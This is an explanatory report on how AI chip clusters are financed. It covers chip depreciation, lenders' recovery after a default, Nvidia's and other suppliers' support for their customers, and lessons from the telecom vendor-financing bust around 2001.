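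So far, rents are evidence against Burry's view. Customers have renewed contracts on two- and three-year-old H100s at the original price, which they would not have done if the chips' economic life were that short. Customers also still rent six-year-old A100s. But this evidence comes from a severe shortage, and most of the chips at issue reached the second half of their assumed lives only in 2026 or will reach it in 2027, while Burry's estimate runs to 2028. A life of three years now looks too short for the H100, but six years remains unproven for the much larger number of chips bought since.

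The accounting matters less to lenders than to shareholders. A longer assumed life brings in no cash, so it doesn't change a loan's coverage ratio. But it can mislead a lender that relies on book value. If the equipment in the $1 billion cluster were depreciated over three years, it would have no book value left to set against the $300 million of debt.

### Taking over a cluster

In June 2025, Morgan Stanley arranged $5 billion of debt for xAI, with interest of up to 12.5 percent. If xAI defaulted, the lenders could take over Colossus, its cluster of 200,000 chips outside Memphis, and rent it to other AI companies until they had recovered their money, according to McNulty.

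The debt comes to $25,000 a chip. If the lenders rented out every chip around the clock at $2.35 an hour, the March 2026 price for an H100, and paid running costs of 57 cents an hour, they would recover the debt and 12.5 percent interest in just under two years. At the October 2025 price of $1.70, it would take a little over three years. Both estimates are optimistic because a cluster that has just changed hands would not be fully rented on its first day.

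An investment fund would also need someone to run the cluster. McNulty argues that much of a cluster's value lies with its operations team, which knows which racks overheat and which cooling loops are unreliable, and may never have written this down. Some faults are hard even for experts to spot. A damaged chip can produce wrong answers without crashing, and a customer may train a model for days before discovering that it is useless. If the staff leave when the borrower fails, the lenders have to quickly hire another operator, who knows that the lenders have little choice. The lenders must also keep paying for electricity and, if the borrower rented its building, keep the landlord from ending the lease.

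Lenders may still do better by running the cluster than by selling it. If rent for the $1 billion cluster halves, they collect $105 million a year after running costs. At 9 percent interest, they would need about three and a half years to recover their $300 million, by which time the chips would be six and a half years old. If rent falls by only 20 percent, they would need about 20 months.

The lenders could instead sell the cluster, either as a working whole or in parts. Recent rents suggest that breaking it up would be costly. 华尔街见闻 reported that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, responded to the November figures by writing that rents for large clusters with fast networks were still rising sharply, and that prices were falling mainly for clusters of fewer than 5,000 chips with slower connections. Musk rents out large clusters, so he has a reason to say this, but it makes sense technically because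 training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly. A lender that sells 20,000 connected chips in small lots also loses most of what the borrower spent on connecting and installing them.

The H200s that Anthropic returned give some idea of the discount for a large quantity. SpaceX is offering them for early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23 percent below the price in actual H200 deals that week, according to 钛媒体's *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell芯片租金最高约35%，并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*. SpaceX is not in default and has time to find tenants, so a lender in a hurry might have to accept less. But part of the discount may reflect an expectation that all rents will be lower by then.

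If a seized cluster sold at a similar discount, the lenders' position after three years would look like this, in millions of dollars:

| Yearly fall in value | Value of the cluster | Shortfall on $300m | Value after a 23% discount | Shortfall on $300m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 512 | 0 | 394 | 0 |
| 30% | 343 | 0 | 264 | 36 |
| 40% | 216 | 84 | 166 | 134 |

Without the discount, the lenders break even if the chips lose about 33 percent of their value a year. The discount lowers that rate to about 27 percent. A residual value guarantee could cover some of the shortfall, if its conditions allow a claim after a default.

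The table still assumes that other lenders are not selling at the same time. Each new generation of chips already lowers the price of old ones. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* explains that used goods normally pass down a chain of buyers, each with less demanding needs, but that this stops working when supply arrives faster than those buyers can absorb it. Used Teslas lost 25 to 30 percent of their value a year after Tesla cut its new-car prices. Their price fell until people who could not have afforded a new car could buy them.

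AI chips may have fewer such buyers than cars do. A buyer of 20,000 chips needs tens of megawatts of power and a suitable building. US export rules also keep Chinese companies from buying the most advanced chips. The most likely bidders are neoclouds and labs, and whatever made one of them default has probably hurt the others. New chips will also compete for the same sites. In June, JPMorgan expected chipmakers to ship 23.3 million AI chips in 2027, up from 10.1 million in 2025, according to Parekh.

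Suppose five lenders are each owed $300 million, secured by a cluster worth $343 million, and each sale of a cluster lowers the price of the next by 10 percent. The first two lenders to sell recover their loans in full. The third gets $278 million, the fourth $250 million and the fifth $225 million. Together these three lose $147 million, even though each cluster was worth more than the debt when the selling began. Each lender therefore has a reason to sell before the others, although those with a good operator and a paying tenant can wait.

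## How do chipmakers and clouds finance their own customers?

Lenders have less reason to worry about the price of used chips if a company stronger than the borrower has promised to help. That company is often the chips' seller, as with Broadcom's guarantee of Anthropic's rent. Nvidia's planned lease platforms may become another example. Suppliers also support their customers in simpler ways, which differ mainly in when the supplier has to pay.

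| Form of support | When the supplier pays | The most it can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Buying the customer's shares | At the start | The sum invested |
| Giving the customer its own shares | As the customer buys chips | Part of the ownership of its business |
| Promising to rent unsold capacity | If the customer cannot find enough tenants | The rent for the whole term |
| Renting back chips it has sold | Throughout the contract | The rent, less the value of the computing |
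| Guaranteeing the customer's lease | If the customer defaults | The agreed maximum |

The oldest kind of supplier finance is letting the customer pay later. Nvidia's payments are normally due shortly after delivery, but it has given some investment-grade customers with large data centres between 90 days and a year to pay, according to its quarterly report for the period to 26 July 2026 (Nvidia, 2026). Customers owed Nvidia $63.1 billion at that date, or about 60 days of revenue, up from 51 days in January. This credit goes to companies that could borrow elsewhere, whereas the forms of finance in the table mostly help companies that would find borrowing harder or more expensive.

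### Shares in the customer

In November 2025, Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Microsoft up to $5 billion. Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft's cloud, Azure, where its Claude models run on Nvidia's chips, according to Nvidia's results. The lab never has to repay an investment like this, and the supplier shares in the gains if the lab succeeds.

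Global Finance's *The Circle Game* (2026) counts Microsoft and Nvidia's investment in Anthropic among the circular deals of 2025, with about $15 billion going in and about $30 billion coming back as spending on Azure. If both companies invest the full amount, their money could cover at most half of that spending. Nvidia gets its part back indirectly, when Microsoft buys chips to serve Anthropic. But nobody can trace particular dollars. Anthropic could spend the $15 billion on salaries and pay Microsoft out of its revenue, and the companies would end up in the same position.

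Huang, then still Nvidia's chief executive, denied in September 2026 that its investments were circular, because the company puts "a little bit of money in, and a lot of money comes back" (quoted in Francis, 2026, *Is there an AI bubble?*). But critics call the deals circular precisely because money comes back. If Huang is right about the proportions, Nvidia's customers get most of their money from other sources. That has become easier for Anthropic. Its revenue in its latest reported quarter was $17.0 billion, according to Francis, which is more than the two suppliers had promised to invest in total.

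### Shares in the supplier

AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, had less spare cash to invest in its customers. In October 2025 it gave OpenAI warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price. They cover up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each. OpenAI can use them in stages as it installs up to 6 gigawatts of AMD's chips and AMD's share price meets set targets, the last of which is $600.

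If OpenAI earned every share and held them all until the price reached $600, the shares would be worth $96 billion, or $16 billion per gigawatt. For comparison, Anthropic's June lease deal raised about $35 billion for slightly more than a gigawatt of Google's chips. The warrants therefore work like a very large discount that AMD's other shareholders pay for, because the new shares would shrink their stake by about a tenth. OpenAI could sell some of the shares to help pay for the chips.

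AMD takes less risk than a supplier that invests cash in advance, because OpenAI gets nothing unless it installs AMD's chips. The discount is also largest when AMD's shares do well, which is when AMD can best afford it. But if the shares do badly, OpenAI gets much less help, and that might be when it is also short of money.

Clouds can also finance their customers. OpenAI owns a stake of about $350 million in CoreWeave, one of its cloud providers, according to Global Finance.

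### Promises to rent

CoreWeave disclosed in September 2025 that Nvidia had agreed to buy, until April 2032, any data-centre capacity that CoreWeave did not sell to other customers. The order had an initial value of $6.3 billion. Nvidia also owned about 5 percent of CoreWeave, Global Finance reports.

By July 2026, Nvidia had committed $36 billion to rent capacity from AI clouds that buy its equipment. It did not list the clouds. Under these agreements, a cloud can stop serving Nvidia whenever another customer offers a better price, and Nvidia's commitment shrinks as other customers take the capacity. Nvidia also receives part of what those customers pay if certain conditions are met.

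In the earlier example of the $1 billion cluster, the SPV needed $247 million of rent in the fourth year, after its three-year contract ended, to cover its running costs and debt. If Nvidia had promised to pay $250 million, the SPV could pay its lenders even if no other tenant appeared. If another tenant offered $300 million, the SPV would take the offer and Nvidia would owe nothing. Under this arrangement, Nvidia bears most of the cost of low rents, but the neocloud still keeps most of the benefit when rents are high.

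Nvidia has paid little or nothing under these agreements so far, because the first significant payments fall due after January 2027. Nobody yet knows how much of the $36 billion it will have to spend. It could owe almost nothing if the rental market is strong, but would have to rent its own chips from many neoclouds at once if the market is weak.

Nvidia also rents chips for its own use. In July it had a separate $29 billion of commitments to clouds for research, including work on open AI models and self-driving car software. In September 2025, it agreed to pay Lambda $1.3 billion over four years for 10,000 servers and another $200 million for 8,000 more, Dina reported, which made it Lambda's largest customer. The 10,000 and 8,000 are probably numbers of chips, not servers. The $1.3 billion deal works out to $3.71 an hour per unit, a plausible rent for one chip. If each unit were a server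 with the usual eight chips, Nvidia would be paying 46 cents an hour per chip, which may not cover electricity, space and staff.

Nvidia sells chips to Lambda and rents them back, although it could keep some of its chips for its own computing. The arrangement gives Nvidia the sale price at once and leaves Lambda to find the building and staff. It also gives Lambda a rental contract that it can borrow against. The deal can therefore meet Nvidia's real need for computing while supporting a customer, and outsiders cannot easily tell how much of the rent Nvidia would have paid if it were not also trying to support Lambda.

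### Guarantees of a customer's lease

Landlords that borrow to build data centres want tenants their lenders will trust to pay the rent. In August 2025, Fluidstack leased space for ten years from TeraWulf, a bitcoin miner that was converting its sites into data centres. Fluidstack was too young to satisfy TeraWulf's lenders, so Google promised to cover up to $1.8 billion of Fluidstack's lease obligations. In return, TeraWulf gave Google warrants for about 8 percent of its shares. Within days, Fluidstack leased more space and Google raised the limit to $3.2 billion.

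Dina notes that Google has guaranteed Fluidstack's rent at data centres that use Google's chips to serve Anthropic. Google therefore supports a sale of its own chips without lending money. It pays only if Fluidstack does not, and it holds warrants that reward it even if Fluidstack pays all its rent.

Nvidia has given similar guarantees to landlords of AI clouds. In July 2026 these guarantees had a combined maximum of $3.5 billion, and the clouds had set aside $712 million to cover part of any loss. Nvidia has also signed about $20 billion of data-centre leases in its own name, with terms of around fifteen years, and expects to pass them on to other companies. These leases go further than a guarantee because Nvidia must pay from the day each one begins unless it finds a tenant to take over, not just if a tenant defaults.

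### Nvidia and OpenAI

Nvidia has tried several ways of supporting OpenAI, and the sums in the headlines have been much larger than the ones it signed for.

| Date | Sum | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Up to $100bn | Letter of intent to invest in OpenAI |
| Early 2026 | $30bn | Purchase of shares |
| July 2026 | About $250bn | Reported guarantee for a data centre in Ohio |
| August 2026 | Up to $105bn | Signed guarantees for part of the Ohio site |

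Under the September 2025 letter, Nvidia would invest in stages as OpenAI installed at least 10 gigawatts of its systems. In November, Nvidia listed the partnership among the highlights of its quarterly results, but in its report to the securities regulator for the same quarter it warned that there was "no assurance" of a definitive agreement, as Global Finance pointed out. Investors who read only the highlights could easily have thought the $100 billion investment was settled.

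Huang said in February 2026 that the $100 billion was "never a commitment", according to The News International's *Is Nvidia's OpenAI financing deal circular risk?* (2026). Nvidia instead bought $30 billion of shares, about 3.5 percent of OpenAI, in a $122 billion funding round that valued the company at $852 billion. The same article reports that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, has said the company uses the money it raises mainly to buy Nvidia's chips. If so, Nvidia will get back much of its $30 billion and will also receive much of the other investors' money.

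According to the July report, Nvidia would guarantee about $250 billion so that OpenAI could lease a 10-gigawatt data centre in Ohio. Unlike an investment, a guarantee gives OpenAI no cash, but it makes the landlord's lenders willing to finance the site. Francis gives a different figure, putting the financing reported that month at $600 billion.

In August, Nvidia signed guarantees for leases between OpenAI and SB Energy, a developer backed by the Japanese investment company SoftBank, and disclosed the main terms:

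- The total is capped at $105 billion and covers about 4.25 gigawatts of computing equipment.
- SB Energy will build in nine phases, and each guarantee generally starts when the lease for that phase does. Nvidia expects the first in its 2029 financial year, which begins in early 2028.
- Nvidia pays only after certain defaults by OpenAI, and only defined parts of the rent and electricity bills.
- Its exposure to each phase falls over a 20-year lease, and the guarantees end if OpenAI obtains a satisfactory credit rating.
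- The site will use only Nvidia's AI systems, with limited exceptions.
- Nvidia may choose to support another 3.8 gigawatts.

So Nvidia currently has no exposure at the site, and it may never be exposed to the full $105 billion at one time. If the nine phases were equal in size and opened a year apart, and the exposure on each declined evenly, the total would peak at about $84 billion. Under the early termination clause, Nvidia stays responsible only while OpenAI's credit is weak, which is when a guarantor is most likely to have to pay.

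Nvidia's guarantee is smaller than the reported $250 billion mostly because it covers less of the site. The guarantee was reported at $25 billion a gigawatt and signed at $24.7 billion a gigawatt. The comparison is rough because the 10 gigawatts may include cooling and other overheads, while the 4.25 gigawatts are for computing equipment alone. If the 8.05 gigawatts in the contract, including the option, are the whole of the reported site, Nvidia is backing 53 percent of the capacity with 42 percent of the $250 billion, somewhat less per gigawatt than reported. It has postponed the decision about the rest of the capacity.

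Nvidia thus signed agreements for 30 percent of the announced sum in one case and 42 percent in the other. Adding up announcements will therefore overstate circular finance, possibly several times over if the same project is counted as both an investment and a guarantee. Announcements can also overstate demand for chips, since a plan to install 10 gigawatts was no firmer than the investment that was supposed to accompany it.

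### Lambda's August loan

Lambda's August 2026 loan combines supplier support with the kind of chip loan that CoreWeave pioneered. Nvidia had already invested in Lambda and supplies all its chips. Lambda's SPV borrowed money to buy more of them and repays the lenders with rent from a customer that Lambda described only as an investment-grade company. A person who spoke to Bloomberg identified that customer as Nvidia, and Dina relied on Bloomberg's report.

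News reports give two sizes for the loan because Lambda offered investors $917 million on 10 August but closed at $926 million, the figure in Pulse 2.0's *Lambda Secures $926 Million GPU Term Loan With Baa2 Investment-Grade Rating* (2026). The extra $9 million may have covered fees and the discount on the debt, which sold for 99.5 cents on the dollar. Lambda had room to borrow more, since investors had shown interest in nearly $2 billion before the formal launch. The SPV must repay the whole loan in instalments by the end of 2030. Lambda matched those repayments to the customer's contract, so these lenders, unlike those behind CoreWeave's DDTL 5.5, do not appear to depend on a later tenant.

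As a rough estimate, if the loan covers 70 percent of the equipment's cost, as CoreWeave's loans do, the equipment costs about $1.3 billion. Most of that goes to Nvidia, directly or through the companies that build servers around its chips. At 7 percent interest, the SPV owes its lenders about $248 million a year. With a coverage ratio of 1.3, it needs $322 million a year after running costs, or $1.4 billion in total by the end of 2030.

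On these assumptions, Nvidia receives most of the $1.3 billion within months and pays at least $1.4 billion in rent over the following four years. The arrangement resembles a loan to Nvidia against its own chips, with the money coming from Lambda's lenders. Nvidia can borrow more cheaply by selling bonds. Those it sold in June, due in 2031, cost it 4.6 percent a year, at least two points less than Lambda pays, so it would sell more bonds if it only wanted money.

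The contract is excellent for lenders, because few companies are more likely to pay their rent than Nvidia, but it is much weaker as evidence of demand for more AI chips. A bank or a drug company that rents 10,000 chips has decided they are worth the price. Nvidia may have decided the same, since its researchers need computing, but it also owns part of Lambda and profits when Lambda buys chips. The Baa2 rating measures only how likely the lenders are to be repaid.

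Outsiders learned about the link because of a leak. According to Dina, the BIS complained in June that suppliers and customers typically disclose little about such deals, and warned that borrowers might pledge the same asset more than once. A lender to another neocloud may be unable to tell whether the customers that seem to prove demand are connected to the chipmaker.

### What Nvidia owns

Nvidia reported stakes in other companies worth about $35 billion in January 2026 and $94 billion in July. Adding some listed shares that it cannot sell for a long period and records elsewhere on its balance sheet brings the totals to $40 billion and $99 billion.

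| | $bn |
|---|---|
| Stakes on 25 January 2026 | 40.0 |
| Shares bought | +42.4 |
| Shares sold | −7.2 |
| Net gains | +23.7 |
| Stakes on 26 July 2026 | 98.9 |

About 60 percent of the increase was new investment, net of sales, and 40 percent was gains, mostly on paper. Nvidia records its stakes in private companies at cost and adjusts their value when it sees a new price, such as in a later funding round. If it pays $1 billion for shares in a lab, and the lab then sells similar shares at twice the price, Nvidia can record a $1 billion gain without receiving any cash.

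Francis is wrong to describe the $99 billion as Nvidia's money in its customers, because Nvidia has put in much less than that and some of the companies are not really customers. In September 2025, for instance, it agreed to invest $5 billion in Intel, a competitor. The growth of Nvidia's listed stakes can also mislead. They rose from $30.2 billion in the April accounts of Nvidia (2026) to $42.8 billion in July, but nearly all of the increase came from private companies that had begun trading on public markets.

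Nvidia kept buying stakes into the autumn. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies' stock in 9 months*, reported that the total to 25 October was nearly twelve times that of the same period in 2025. Subtracting the first six months from that total leaves $15.7 billion for the latest quarter, when Nvidia's revenue was $115.8 billion. The stakes would therefore have been worth about $116 billion in late October, less anything Nvidia sold during the quarter.

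Nvidia's gains on its shares in other companies shrank from $15.9 billion in the quarter to April to $7.8 billion in the quarter to July and $1.8 billion in the quarter to October. The last figure includes a $1 billion loss on private companies. A portfolio that grows mainly through new purchases needs a steady supply of cash. In the first half of the financial year, Nvidia spent $42.4 billion on other companies' shares and $39.0 billion on its own, a total of $7 billion more than its operations brought in. It also sold $25 billion of bonds in June. Nvidia could easily have paid for its investments alone, but to pay for buybacks and dividends as well, it had to borrow or sell other assets.

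### Financing after Huang

Huang resigned on 12 November 2026, after the disclosure of personal behaviour that the chair of Nvidia's board called inconsistent with the company's code of conduct. The board does not intend to reinstate him, according to *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026). Colette Kress, the finance chief since 2013, is interim chief executive. Financing was not the reason for the change, but Kress had been wary of some of Huang's deals, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *'I don't even need you guys'* (Dina, 2026).

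By that account, Nvidia had started to pull back while Huang was still in charge. It announced a financing programme in July, and about a month later Huang and Kress were questioning what some of the deals would earn. In August, after Kress became sceptical, Nvidia reduced its support for the Ohio site, and by the end of the month it had paused other deals. Huang asked his staff for a way to judge whether guarantees for smaller companies were worth giving. In October, he told the heads of neoclouds to make their customers pay in advance.

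Huang had also told his finance team that large clouds planned to use other companies' chips, which would leave Nvidia with more silicon wafers and memory on order than it needed. Its supply commitments had risen from $119 billion to $279 billion in one quarter. This gave Nvidia a reason to keep helping its smaller customers buy chips, even if it doubted their credit.

Kress told analysts on 17 November that Nvidia would still finance selected customers' data centres, but only after closely examining each company and its plans. She also wanted to use Nvidia's money to help suppliers expand. She said Nvidia's guarantees apply only once a project's financing, land, power and chip orders are in hand, and called this a clarification rather than a new policy. Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026) reported that the condition had not been public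 before. However, Nvidia had already disclosed the main point in its August filing, which stated that each Ohio guarantee generally starts with its lease. This supports Kress's description.

The amounts do not show a clear retreat. The July column below includes the Ohio guarantees, which Nvidia signed in August.

| Nvidia's promises ($bn) | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantees for the Ohio site | 105 | 105 |
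| Other guarantees | 3.5 | 13 |
| Capacity it may have to rent from AI clouds | 36 | 32 |
| Leases it expects to pass on | 20 | – |

The figures in the first column add up to $164.5 billion. The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* adds $7 billion of direct investments to that sum, as Parekh explains. The title is misleading, since more than 60 percent of the total backs OpenAI's lease rather than a neocloud. Osmonbekov reported that Kress gave the October figures on the call. If she used the same counting method as the filing, Nvidia's other guarantees almost quadrupled in three months, while its promises to rent capacity fell slightly. Those promises may have fallen only because the clouds found other tenants.

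This is weak evidence of what Kress will do, because the quarter ended before she took over. The $15.7 billion of share purchases is also weak evidence, because Nvidia had already committed in July to invest $18 billion by the end of January 2027, subject to conditions. James Kisner, an analyst at Water Tower Research, told Osmonbekov that he expects Kress to continue Huang's approach with slightly more caution. Start-ups that counted on Nvidia's money expect it to cut back more than that, according to Dina.

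Kress cannot withdraw the guarantees Nvidia has signed, but she can refuse new ones. The largest open decision is the option on another 3.8 gigawatts in Ohio, which Nvidia can decline. At the same rate as the signed guarantees, it would add about $94 billion and bring Nvidia's backing for the site to $199 billion, much closer to the sum in the July headlines.

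## When is it sound for a supplier to fund its customers?

Economists have long wondered why companies let their business customers pay later, since banks specialize in judging borrowers and should lend to any customer that deserves credit. Yet many firms use up their bank credit and then borrow from suppliers at more than 40 percent a year, as Burkart and Ellingsen point out in *In-Kind Finance* (2004). They do this by passing up discounts for prompt payment. A customer that could settle a $100 bill for $98 after ten days, but pays in full after thirty, has borrowed $98 for twenty days at about 2 percent, or 45 percent a year when compounded.

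### What a supplier has that a bank lacks

Petersen and Rajan (1997) found in *Trade Credit* that small firms used more supplier credit when banks would not lend to them. Suppliers could lend because they learned about buyers more easily than banks did and could resell repossessed goods for more. Suppliers also had what Petersen and Rajan call an implicit equity stake, because a supplier that keeps a customer in business profits from what the customer buys later.

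Burkart and Ellingsen add that a dishonest or desperate borrower can spend cash on anything, but finds it harder to misuse delivered goods. By that reasoning, a chipmaker takes less risk when it supports a lease on particular chips than when it buys shares in an AI lab, which can spend the money as it likes.

Frost, Kansal and colleagues (2026) apply the argument about information to AI in a BIS bulletin, *Circular relationships among AI firms*. A supplier can see how intensively a customer uses its products and how fast the customer's business is growing. This advantage weakens if a chipmaker's own money pays for the orders, because a growing order book is then poor evidence of demand. Frost and colleagues also note that companies invest to secure essential inputs. That reason applies better when the customer funds the supplier, as Kress wants Nvidia to do with its own suppliers.

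The supplier's profit margin may matter more than any of this. Nvidia spends only about 25 cents on production for each dollar of sales, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Suppose a supplier with that margin sells a $100 server on credit to a customer with a 40 percent chance of default, and expects to recover $20 if the customer defaults. On average, it would receive $68. A bank that lent the customer $100 would lose $32 on average before interest, but the supplier would make $43 after subtracting its $25 production cost.

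That holds only if the server would otherwise have gone unsold. If somebody else would have paid $100 in cash, the supplier is $32 worse off for having lent, like the bank. For much of 2026 chips were scarce, so Nvidia had little need to lend in order to sell. It had better reasons to support customers, such as keeping AI labs from moving to Google's TPUs. But its supply commitments rose from $279 billion in July to $390 billion in October. That would cover more than three years of production at that quarter's cost of about $29 billion, though Nvidia expects to grow and some of the money may reserve factory capacity. If Nvidia ends up with more chips than cash buyers, lending to weak customers will look more profitable just as those customers become more likely to default.

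A supplier also gains if its market grows sooner, but its rivals may share the gain. Lucent, the largest American maker of telephone equipment in the 1990s, gave the internet start-up Jato a $50 million credit line in 1999. Jato used the credit to buy virtually all its network equipment, including some from another manufacturer, according to eWeek's *Defaults Still Haunt Lucent* (2001). Nvidia has guarded against this in Ohio, where its guarantees cover a site that will use Nvidia systems almost exclusively.

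A supplier's ability to borrow cheaply does not by itself justify lending to its customers. The economist Noah Smith (2025) argues in *Should we worry about AI's circular deals?* that it makes financial sense for Nvidia to support OpenAI because Nvidia can raise money more cheaply. Suppose Nvidia borrows at 4.6 percent, as it did in June, and lends to a start-up at 7 percent when other lenders would want 10. Nvidia would earn 2.4 points for a risk that others price at 5.4. Nvidia can borrow cheaply because it is safe, but that doesn't make the start-up any safer. The loan pays only if better information, easier resale or extra chip sales are worth at least the missing 3 points.

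### Car loans and computer leases

General Motors set up a finance company, GMAC, in 1919 to fund the making and buying of its cars, according to the blog post *Did AI critics find their smoking gun* (2025). Smith also uses GM as his example of healthy supplier finance. Drivers paid a deposit and then monthly instalments from their wages, which did not depend on the car industry's share prices or a new round of investment. If a driver stopped paying, a dealer could resell the car to any of thousands of local buyers.

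The loans were also small and numerous. If 100,000 borrowers each have a 3 percent chance of default, independent of one another, the lender will usually see between 2,900 and 3,100 defaults and can set its interest rates to cover them. In recessions many borrowers default together, but GMAC survived many recessions. It did need a government rescue of about $17 billion after the 2008 financial crisis, mainly because it had moved into mortgages.

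Computers are a closer comparison to AI chips, because both age quickly. For decades IBM rented out most of its machines instead of selling them. The business lasted because the customers were mostly established companies and government agencies, IBM had enough cash to wait while the rent came in, and IBM decided when a better model would make the old ones obsolete.

Investors who bought IBM computers and leased them out had no such control. In the 1970s, the insurance market Lloyd's of London insured some of them against customers ending their leases early. When IBM brought out much cheaper machines at the end of the decade, customers sent the old ones back, and the insurers lost hundreds of millions of dollars. An investor in a chip lease today runs a similar risk from Nvidia's or Broadcom's next product, unless the chipmaker has agreed to share the loss.

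### The telecom bust

A 1996 law opened American local telephone markets to competition, and start-ups raced to build networks before they had many customers. Equipment makers lent them the money. eWeek's *Vendor Financing Backfires* says some suppliers may have recognised hopeless business plans but felt unable to turn down the contracts. In the article, the consultant Andy Belt described financing as "table stakes". Peterson's *Vendor finance*, in the magazine Euromoney, says some of the boom's biggest and most reckless lenders were industrial companies rather than banks.

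The table combines eWeek's figures for credit with the sales that three of the suppliers reported for their financial years.

| Supplier | Credit to customers | Sales at the peak | Sales in 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucent | $5.7bn committed in 2000 | $38bn (1999) | $12bn |
| Nortel | $4.1bn committed at the end of 2000 | $30bn (2000) | $11bn |
| Cisco | $1.1bn offered in early 2001, of $2bn available | $22bn (2001) | $19bn |

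Lucent spun off several businesses in these years, which makes its fall look larger than it was. Cisco lent the least, mostly through leases, and its sales held up best. This is weak evidence that cautious lending helped, because Cisco also sold more to ordinary businesses and less to telephone companies.

Lucent's best-known borrower was Winstar, which sold wireless broadband to offices. Lucent opened a credit line for it in October 1998. Winstar had drawn $700 million when Lucent refused to lend it another $90 million, according to the news report *Winstar Files for Chapter 11, Sues Lucent*. In April 2001, Winstar missed about $75 million in interest payments, filed for bankruptcy and sued Lucent for $10 billion, as Gregson reported in *Winstar bankruptcy, lawsuit detail ugly side of vendor financing* (2001).

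Lucent's decision to refuse Winstar another $90 million was not an obvious one. If the loan had raised Lucent's recovery on the first $700 million by 13 percentage points, or $91 million, it would have been worth making even if Winstar never repaid any of it. A supplier in this position can easily convince itself to keep lending.

In 2005, after Lucent had already lost money on its loan to Winstar, a bankruptcy judge ordered it to pay Winstar's trustee $244 million plus interest, according to InternetNews' *Lucent Loses First Round of Bankruptcy Suit*. A bankrupt company's trustee can reclaim some payments that creditors received in the three months before the bankruptcy, or in the twelve months before if the creditor was an insider. Insiders are usually directors or related companies, but the court held that Lucent had enough control over Winstar to count as one. A chipmaker that dictates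 what a struggling customer buys could face the same claim.

Collateral did little to protect suppliers when their customers failed. Nortel extended $150 million of credit to NETtel, which went bankrupt in October 2000, and the highest bid for all of NETtel's assets that December was $21.4 million. If Nortel had lent the full amount and been the only creditor, it would have recovered 14 cents on the dollar. The natural buyers of NETtel's equipment were other start-ups in the same trouble, which undercut the advantage suppliers are supposed to have in reselling their own products. Cisco had extended $180 million to ICG, another customer that went bankrupt. Lucent set aside roughly $3.5 billion for bad debts and customer loans over its 2001 and 2002 financial years.

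### How ending the credit ended the orders

Jato had bought nearly everything on Lucent's credit, so without the credit there would have been no orders. Suppose a supplier sells $10 billion of equipment a year, including $2 billion to start-ups that buy it with the supplier's loans and owe $4 billion in all. If the supplier becomes nervous and stops lending, its sales fall to $8 billion the following year. If half the debt then goes bad and it recovers 14 cents on the dollar, as in the NETtel calculation, it also loses $1.7 billion on old loans. Liquidators sell the failed companies' barely used equipment, which further reduces orders for new equipment.

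The losses leave the supplier with less to lend to the customers that survive. In early 2001 Lucent arranged $6.5 billion of credit lines for itself, and an analyst told Computerworld that it needed new financing for day-to-day operations. Lucent was in no position to sell more shares, according to Knowledge at Wharton. It also tried and failed to sell investors $425 million of debt from its financing of TeleCorp, a mobile operator, according to GlobalCapital's *No Rally In Sight For Downtrodden Telecom Sector*.

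Supplier credit did not cause most of the collapse, though. Lucent's yearly sales fell by about $26 billion, more than four times all the credit it had committed in 2000. Even allowing for the spin-offs, most of the lost orders must have come from customers that had paid with their own revenue or with money from banks and bondholders. Supplier credit made the boom somewhat bigger and left the suppliers with bad loans on top of lost sales. The US securities regulator, the SEC (2004), also charged Lucent with a $1.1 billion accounting fraud and accused a former Winstar officer of helping.

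### Is AI going the same way?

Whether it is sound for a supplier to fund its customers depends on whether the supplier could absorb the loss if the deal failed and whether the customer can pay without another loan. Rana Foroohar, a Financial Times columnist, discusses the possible collapse of the "Jenga tower" of Nvidia's vendor financing in *This is the problem with the circular AI economy* (2026). ComSoc's *Huge Risks for the proposed $500B AI Investments* (2026), a post on a communications engineers' blog, argues that lenders would not need a special consortium and Nvidia's involvement if AI projects had proven cash flows and durable collateral. That need is not enough to show that the funding is unsound. Petersen and Rajan found that firms turn to suppliers when banks refuse them, so a gap in ordinary lending is the usual reason for supplier finance, in good cases as well as bad ones.

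AI chips seem to be in much heavier use than the fibre from the telecom boom, much of which carried no traffic when its owners failed. Customers have renewed contracts for three-year-old H100s at the original rent. This evidence is indirect, because customers with take-or-pay contracts pay for idle chips too, and some start-ups have been trying to offload computing they rented. November's fall in rents may be the beginning of a surplus, but the comparison with unlit fibre fails on the figures so far.

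The comparison with Lucent, which had no profit to draw on in 2001, fails more clearly on the supplier's finances. Nvidia's operations generated about $74 billion in cash in the six months to July 2026, so its $164.5 billion of promises equaled about 13 months of cash flow. In the quarter to October it made a net profit of $65.3 billion, according to AiSeek's *NVIDIA posts record $115.8 billion in revenue* (2026). If OpenAI defaulted on every Ohio lease as soon as it began, and Nvidia paid the whole $105 billion in equal parts over 20 years, Nvidia would pay $5.25 billion a year, about as much as it earned each week in that quarter.

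If demand for AI collapsed and Nvidia's profit fell by 90 percent, it would still earn about $26 billion a year, five times the Ohio bill. The $390 billion it has promised its own suppliers is the greater danger. Cisco faced the same danger in 2001, when it wrote off about $2.2 billion of surplus parts, twice the customer financing it had offered that year.

Smith reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. In an essay republished by Asia Times, he argues that nearly all of Nvidia's revenue already depends on AI, so an AI bust would hurt it badly whether or not it held stakes in its customers. The circular deals add some leverage to that existing exposure. He also thinks they may spread Nvidia's risk, because four customers provided more than half its revenue in early 2025. Revenue since then gives this some support. The table shows Nvidia's data-centre sales for the quarter to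 October; the 2025 figures are calculated from growth rates given by secwatch.observer.

| Customers | 2025 ($bn) | 2026 ($bn) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers | 35 | 60.1 | 71% |
| AI clouds, industrial companies and other businesses | 16 | 47.5 | 195% |

The hyperscalers' share fell from 69 to 56 percent in a year. But the faster-growing group includes the neoclouds, so Nvidia now depends somewhat less on very strong companies and more on weaker ones. The hyperscalers also rent computing to the same few AI labs that the neoclouds serve, so the final users are less varied than the buyers.

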